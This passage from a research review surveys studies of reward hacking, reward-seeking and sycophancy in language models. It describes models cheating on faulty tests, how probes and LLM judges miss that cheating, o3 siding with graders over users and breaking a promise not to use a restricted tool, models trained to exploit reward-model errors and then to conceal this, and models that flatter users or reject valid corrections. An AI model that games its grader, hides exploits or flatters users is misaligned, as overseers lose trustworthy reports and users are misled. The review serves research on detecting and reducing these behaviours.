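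Overall accuracy was a poor guide to which monitors worked. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, was right about 80 percent of the time, yet the penalty based on it kept cheating at zero. An LLM judge was right only about half the time during training. Penalties based on its verdicts helped because it caught most of the cheating, but it also flagged many legitimate programs, and the model got worse at programming. With screening, the model learned to cheat in two of the three runs that used this judge. In one of them, answers grew much longer, and the judge missed more cheating in long answers.

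The team didn't test a reporting channel, which might have revealed exploits that the monitor missed. But a penalty can work even if the policy doesn't recognize its behavior as an exploit.

### Giving the model permission to cheat

Inoculation prompting leaves the reward for cheating in place but changes the model's instructions. During training, developers add a line to the prompt that allows or requests the exploit, and they remove it before deployment. A model that cheats under this prompt is acting within its instructions, so training is less likely to make it dishonest in general. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains this as moving the triggers for bad behaviour outside the prompts that a model normally sees.

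This could stop the model from cheating when the extra line is gone, and learning to cheat might do less damage to its behaviour elsewhere. Based on earlier research, Dearnaley estimates that it reduces that wider damage by roughly 75 to 90 percent.

Results on the first benefit vary. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters learned to cheat on arithmetic puzzles while their prompt included a line pointing to the exploit. They cheated nearly 100 percent of the time with that line and hardly ever without it. The protection was only partial in the run_tests() environment, where some models rarely cheated once the line was removed, but others had almost fully learned to cheat without it. The most effective prompt described the loophole in detail, but it did the most harm to the model's programming ability. Developers can write such a prompt only for loopholes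 they know about.

Giving a model permission to reward hack in advance seems to work less well. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The researchers then trained it on programming problems with incorrect tests, where it could score only by cheating. The documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

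With inoculation, the policy spends part of its training practising the exploit instead of the task, and developers don't learn which tests are faulty. Reporting would avoid both problems, but it also relies on behaviour requested in a prompt not spreading to other prompts. Because the training prompts would ask for reports, Dearnaley expects the habit of searching for exploits to stay mostly confined to prompts that ask for reports. The mixed results with inoculation make that less certain.

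### Models that side with the grader

The case against rewarding reports begins with *reward-seeking*, or acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. In one test, a user asked a version of o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of data suggested that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

A model might suspect that a prompt like this is a test, so its answer isn't a reliable measurement. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead changed the model's beliefs through training. They wrote fictional articles, papers and textbooks about what graders reward and what other parties want, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions.

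For example, one copy learns that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) while users prefer ordinary loops. The other learns the reverse. Both copies then write programs, and the researchers calculate

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them − rate when the user wants them

If the first copy uses comprehensions 70 percent of the time and the second 40 percent, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. If the model followed users instead, the gap would be negative. A general tendency to use comprehensions, or to use whatever the documents mention, would raise both rates and cancel out.

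Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of o3 saved throughout a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, whether it conflicted with the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European regulation. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties, the gap stayed small and changed much less. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular.

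The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, which it needed to finish the task. Whether a late version of o3 kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed graders reward honesty or finishing the task. This belief made little difference for an early version.

To check the method, the team applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to hack. Its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. So the method detected the expected difference, although even the ordinary model leaned towards the grader.

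A serious problem with rewarding objections is that a reward-seeking policy would report faulty tests only while it believed that reporting earned the most reward. Developers would see honest reports throughout training and might conclude that the policy had become honest. If it later believed that reporting no longer earned reward, it could go back to exploiting the tests. The right-of-appeal proposal might make this worse, because it trains the policy to predict an adjudicator's rulings.

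Ordinary training was enough to make o3 more reward-seeking. A policy that isn't allowed to criticise its grader may still learn about the grader, so developers may get a reward-seeking model whether or not they allow criticism.

### Knowing about errors and profiting from them

An experiment at Anthropic separates knowledge of a grader's errors from the willingness to exploit them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents that described 52 errors in reward models. According to the documents, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even when it doesn't belong, and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor.

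After reading the documents, the model exploited these errors about as often as before. The team then trained it to exploit 47 of them, first by imitation and then with a reward. It became much more likely to exploit those errors and the other five, which it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

The model even exploited errors it had just read about. The team gave it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models score answers higher when they contain blocks of computer code, and asked it about a different article, on solar panels. The model put part of its answer in a code block. It was less likely to do this when the article attributed the preference to someone else, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers, so it wasn't just copying what it had read.

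Both the knowledge and the reward mattered. A model given the later training but not the documents exploited the unrewarded errors much less. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Their model also exploited errors it had never practised exploiting, but only after training on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers, since training it to imitate high-scoring answers was not enough.

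Both teams set out to create a model that exploits its grader, so their experiments show that training can produce this behavior, but not how often ordinary training does. They also show how easily a reward can lead a model to use what it knows to hide its behavior. At first, the models sometimes admitted to exploiting the grader when asked. The teams then trained them to hide it, and in the replication the admissions almost disappeared.

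### Why the reward for the exploit matters

These findings are more compatible than they appear. The models Gomez tested often knew that a test was faulty, and many used that knowledge honestly when they had a way to report the fault and a rule against cheating. The Anthropic model knew of 52 errors but exploited them more often only after training rewarded it for doing so. Teaching a model about its grader's faults therefore seems less dangerous than rewarding it for exploiting them.

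If that is right, the details of the reward matter a great deal. Rewarding a report more than an exploit should help, provided the adjudicator accepts most true reports. Schemes that let a policy keep the score from an exploit it has admitted, as confessions do, are riskier because the policy learns to describe the error and still earns a reward for exploiting it. That is close to the combination that spread to new errors in the Anthropic experiment. But ordinary training also rewards exploits that nobody notices, so such a scheme might still be an improvement.

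Developers can also have a different model search for faults. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training the MiMo language model, describes a "hack agent" that looks for leaked answers and other weaknesses in programming environments before training. The model being trained then doesn't have to practise finding exploits, although the hack agent can miss some that the model later discovers.

One reason to keep the two models apart is that a model trained to game a grader on programming tasks also became more sycophantic, although its training did not reward sycophancy (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*). But that model was rewarded for exploiting errors, and rewarding a model for reporting them might have a different effect.

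### Taking the channel away

The missing experiment is to train a model with a rewarded reporting channel, remove the channel, and measure how often the model cheats. The run_tests() environment would be a good place to start because a training run takes only about three hours on four GPUs. The model would need a prompt that encourages it to look for faults, because at first it almost never finds the loophole.

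One group of models would train with the rewarded channel. Others would train with an unrewarded channel, a penalty for cheating, or no remedy. Researchers would then remove the channel and the prompt about it, and test all the models on the original loophole and on new ones. They should also include secure tests during training to count false reports.

The comparison with the penalty group matters because a policy trained to report the loophole has had little practice exploiting it, so it might cheat rarely at first whether or not it has become more honest. Researchers could check this by continuing to train both groups without any remedy. The original model took 80 to 100 steps to start cheating. If the models that had filed reports started much sooner than the penalised ones, they would have learned from the channel where the loophole was without becoming less willing to use it. If they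 took longer, or mentioned the loophole in their answers once they had no tool for reporting it, that would be good evidence that the honesty had carried over.

A variation on the Anthropic experiment could test this more directly. Researchers would teach a model about the same 52 errors, reward it for reporting 47 of them, and see whether it reported or exploited the other five. They could then use Højmark and colleagues' method to convince one copy that graders no longer reward reports. If that copy went back to exploiting errors, its honesty had depended on the reward.

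Neither experiment would fully settle how a commercial model behaves in use, partly because larger models are better at recognising tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of failures in the company's own alignment evaluations doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. But if the small models went back to cheating once the channel was removed, developers who reward reports would have a strong reason to keep the channel open after training and to keep someone reading the reports.

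## Whether contesting graders makes models less sycophantic

A model that honestly reports faulty tests may still flatter its users. But its honesty about tests might carry over to conversations, and critics might persuade raters to stop rewarding flattery. There is good evidence that raters do reward it.

### What raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) studied 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. A language model described each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and the team tested which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful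 answers when other things were equal.

The team then tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, on 266 misconceptions. It scored a well-written answer that agreed with the user's misconception above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. A correction that came with an explanation usually beat the sycophantic answer, but the sycophantic answer still won 45 percent of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Explaining the error, which is a critic's job, therefore helped a great deal. Sharma and colleagues mention debate and other ways of helping raters among the possible remedies.

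The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is a less encouraging case. OpenAI believes that several changes, including the new reward for users' thumbs-up ratings, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the release, the model did well on the company's standard tests, and the users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that might have confirmed their concern. The testers had in effect objected to the grader, but OpenAI released the update because users, whose tastes matched the grader's, approved of it.

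That taste seems to be common. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. (A chart caption in The Decoder puts the models 38 to 55 percentage points above a human rate of 39 percent, so the 49 percent is probably a difference in percentage points.) In experiments with 2,405 people, those who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right in a conflict and less willing to repair it. They also rated those replies as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. This held even when they discussed a real conflict from their own lives.

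### When the error is a matter of taste

Objections to flattery can rarely be settled by checking a number, as an objection to the Fibonacci test can. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and is told "You did what's right for you," which flatters the user even though it contradicts them. A critic could object that the reply ignores the other people involved, and a rater could answer that it was kind, but no test would show which of them was right.

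The policy could still write two replies that differ only in whether they side with the user, and show that the rater picks the one that does. That would prove that the rater prefers agreement, but not that it is wrong to. This preference is harder to call an error than a test that passes one useless Fibonacci program and fails another, because many people would defend a supportive reply.

When a model objects that a grader rewarded agreement, the person ruling on the objection may also like agreement. A model rewarded for winning these rulings might learn to make objections that such a person would welcome, for example that a reply wasn't warm enough. Kenton and colleagues expected sycophantic arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones on tasks without checkable answers. Even in mathematics, where answers can be checked, critics trained to win have made spurious objections.

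Choosing adjudicators with no personal stake might help. In experiments by Sharma and colleagues, crowdworkers judged replies to somebody else's misconception and mostly preferred a correction with an explanation. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the people who preferred flattery were judging replies about their own behaviour, or behaviour they imagined as their own. The comparison is loose because one study used facts and the other personal conflicts. The crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, and they couldn't look anything up.

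Researchers often cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) as evidence that training makes raters' mistakes worse. It reports that after RLHF, people's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24 percent on reading-comprehension questions and 18 percent on programming problems. Other researchers later found serious bugs in the code. For the reading questions, the training program cut each story off after 482 tokens, so the policy usually lacked the information needed to answer, and the reward model received none of the story.

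When the critics gave the full story to both and used a newer model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose with the reward instead of falling. They reran only one of the training set-ups and didn't repeat the tests with people. The original team replied that withholding the full story imitates raters who have no time to check. The original paper is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. It may be better evidence about graders who can't see all the facts, which is roughly the position of a rater who hears one side of a quarrel. Even this is uncertain, because when the critics used the newer model but withheld the full story again, accuracy was lower but no longer fell as the reward rose.

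### Sycophancy without a wrong score

Contesting a score can reduce sycophancy only if a wrong score caused it. Yang and colleagues measured how often three open models validated users, avoided direct guidance or accepted a doubtful premise. The models did so in 41 to 53 percent of cases before they were trained to imitate example answers, and in 75 to 84 percent afterwards. Preference training then made little difference. This kind of sycophancy grew most during imitation training, which has no grader and so gives the model no score to contest.

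A model can learn sycophancy even from examples that contain no mistakes. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers trained a model on greatest common divisor problems in which the user always proposed the right answer and the model always confirmed it. An honest critic would have found nothing to criticise in these examples, but the model learned to confirm users' wrong answers too.

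Preference data can have a similar effect. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined the comparisons used to train the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, an open model, and found no overt sycophantic agreement in them. In this kind of training, one model writes the preferred answers and another writes the rejected ones. The more sycophantic the first model was relative to the second, the more sycophantic the trained model tended to be. A critic who reviewed the comparisons one at a time would miss this, but an audit of the models that wrote the answers might catch it.

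It also matters whether a sycophantic policy knows a better answer. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) asked four recent OpenAI and Anthropic models factual questions that included a user's wrong suggestion. They told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The suggestion swayed the models about as much in both cases. The same wrong answer swayed them more when it came from an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool.

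This looks more like giving too much weight to weak evidence than trying to please someone. If so, a policy that agrees with a mistaken user may actually judge its answer correct, and it would have nothing to confess.

Moral judgements may be different. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared what seven models told users about the users' behaviour or opinions with the same models' independent judgements. The verdicts differed significantly for every model, and the replies to users were more agreeable or more non-committal. A critic might help here even if it has the same weights as the policy, because it could read the case without replying to the person involved and give the rater the verdict that the policy softened.

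### Penalising flattery in the reward

Researchers have tried to remove the reward for flattery without asking the policy to object. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe to detect signs of sycophancy in a reward model's internal activity while it reads an answer. They then subtracted the probe's score from the reward:

adjusted reward = original reward − λ × sycophancy score

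The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. It was chosen so that the penalty varied from one answer to the next about three quarters as much as the original reward did.

To test the method, the researchers asked a model for feedback on 300 poems, saying in some requests that the user liked the poem and in others that the user disliked it. They generated up to 32 pieces of feedback per request and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more candidates made the feedback follow the user's opinion more closely under the original reward and less closely under the adjusted one.

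The method has the advantage that no rater has to admit to liking flattery. But Papadatos and Freedman only selected among finished answers, and a policy trained with reinforcement learning might find forms of flattery that the probe misses. They acknowledge that probes can be brittle. Their measure also has a gap, because a model that gave every poem the same review would pass.

Simpler and more targeted methods can also reduce sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the conversation given to the Claude 2 reward model, it selected less sycophantic answers. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) uses probes to find the neurons most closely linked to sycophancy and retrains only those. In two small Gemma models, this reduced the preference for sycophantic answers on four tests.

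### When the user is right

A model that never gives in to its users is also unhelpful, because users are often right. Kim and Khashabi measured how often eight models accepted right and wrong challenges to their answers. When a user just asserted a different answer, the models accepted 93 percent of the right challenges and 76 percent of the wrong ones. When the models compared the two answers side by side, they accepted about 56 percent of the right challenges and 31 percent of the wrong ones. They distinguished right from wrong better in the comparison, where the gap between the two rates was about 25 percentage points instead of 17.

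About half the challenges in this experiment were right, so the models became more accurate overall even though they yielded indiscriminately. If they kept accepting blunt assertions at the same rates, yielding to them would reduce accuracy if fewer than about 45 percent of the challenges were right.

Training against sycophancy can make models reject good corrections. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly. A user suggested the right answer to each, adding "I am not sure". Three models trained on examples of disagreeing with mistaken users accepted only 27 to 47 percent of these corrections. When the models were instead prompted to reason step by step, they accepted 61 to 75 percent, but the prompting did little or nothing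 to stop them from giving in to mistaken users. The published comparison leaves out models given neither the training nor the prompt, so it doesn't show exactly how much the training reduced acceptance of correct suggestions.

The team's own method did better on both measures. It searches for good lines of reasoning and rewards each step that makes the correct answer more certain. The trained models accepted 65 to 80 percent of valid corrections and gave truthful answers 50 to 60 percent of the time after a user questioned a correct answer, compared with 12 to 18 percent before training. But this reward depends on knowing the correct answer, and developers often don't know it in the conversations where flattery matters most.

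Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found a similar trade-off in four open models on four sets of questions. They trained the models to keep correct answers when a user disagreed without giving evidence. On a fact-checking task, this made Llama 3.1 8B give in 33 percentage points less often. But when the model was wrong and received real evidence, it corrected itself 49 to 54 points less often. The training made models give in less to unsupported disagreement in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, but in 9 of those 12 the model became less responsive to evidence in at least one test. Training models both to resist unsupported disagreement and to respond to evidence helped, but in 7 of the 16 combinations the two skills still didn't improve together.

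Commercial models differ in the same way. In experiments by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78 percent of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27 and 98 percent. Half of the suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 was also rejecting useful corrections. Telling models not to be sycophantic made them less likely to adopt suggestions from either source. In two small open models, removing 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy also made the models less responsive to reliable sources, so the two behaviours seem to depend partly on the same weights.

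The trade-off may be partly due to short answers. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when a model can't finish its reasoning, reducing sycophancy also reduces self-correction. When the model has enough room to reason, the two no longer fall together, and self-correction becomes the larger effect.

Rewarding objections could produce the same overcorrection. If adjudicators uphold too many of a policy's objections, the policy may learn to disagree even with users who are right. A critic that attacks every answer adds to this risk only if the rater penalizes agreement in general, rather than just agreement without good reason.

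### Agreement that depends on the evidence

Making a model's agreement depend on the evidence is a better goal than making it agree less. The model should become more likely to agree as the support for a claim gets stronger, not because the user insists or would be pleased. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue that a model's answer should be judged by the support available at the time. A model that rejects a baseless claim hasn't made a mistake just because the claim later turns out to be true.

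The invented counts below show why tests need to include users who are right. Each model talks to 100 users who make a false claim without evidence and 100 who make a true claim with good evidence.

| Model | Agrees with mistaken users | Agrees with users who are right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Always disagrees | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained only to resist pressure | 10 | 35 | 25 |
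| Follows the evidence | 15 | 90 | 75 |

A test that counted only agreement with mistaken users would give first place to the model that always disagrees and third place to the model that follows the evidence. Scoring by the difference between the two counts puts the evidence-following model well ahead and gives the first two models zero.

Some recent tests distinguish sycophancy from justified agreement. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) tests models on each question with unsupported pressure from the user, with new information, and with both. It counts a model as sycophantic if it follows the pressure and as stubborn if it keeps its old answer despite the information. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes SycoDrift, a test that labels each user's claim as valid or not so that justified agreement doesn't count as sycophancy.

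Personal advice has no answer key, but a model can still contradict itself. One benchmark that Yang and colleagues used includes 1,591 pairs of posts, each pair describing a personal conflict from both sides. A model that tells both people they did nothing wrong counts as sycophantic, regardless of how a rater judges its tone. Such a pair is probably the closest a critic could come to showing an adjudicator a demonstrated exploit. It is less conclusive than a pair of bad programs, because a retelling can leave out important facts and sometimes neither person did anything wrong. Developers would also have to check that the model doesn't simply condemn both people.

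### The missing experiment

The studies covered here provide no direct evidence that training models to contest their graders makes them less sycophantic. None of the experiments on critics, confessions and reporting tools described above trained a model to contest its grader and then measured whether it agreed less with mistaken users. The sycophancy studies measured agreement, but didn't train models to contest their graders.

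The closest result comes from Abbasloo and Cheng, whose training made models abandon fewer correct answers when other models challenged them. The effect may well carry over to cases where a user challenges a fact, but the training rewarded models for judging objections rather than raising them.

The result is also only weak evidence about flattery. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found no consistent sign that deferring to users on facts shares a mechanism with overpraising their work or endorsing their moral views. A model could learn to stand by a correct fact when a user disputes it and still overpraise the user's writing.

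There is some evidence that habits a model learns with its grader can carry over to users, since a model trained to game its grader on programming tasks also became more sycophantic. To test whether honest habits carry over too, researchers could reward one group of models for reporting faulty programming tests and train another group on the same tasks without that reward. Both groups would then talk to users who are right and users who are wrong, and give advice on conflicts told from each side. Because the rewarded reports would concern only code, any advantage the first group showed with users would have to come from habits learned on the programming tasks.

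A third group of models could test critics more directly by having a critic comment on replies to users before independent raters score those replies. If a group agreed less often with mistaken users but just as often with users who were right, contesting graders would have made it less sycophantic. If both rates of agreement fell by the same amount, the models would only have learned to disagree more often.
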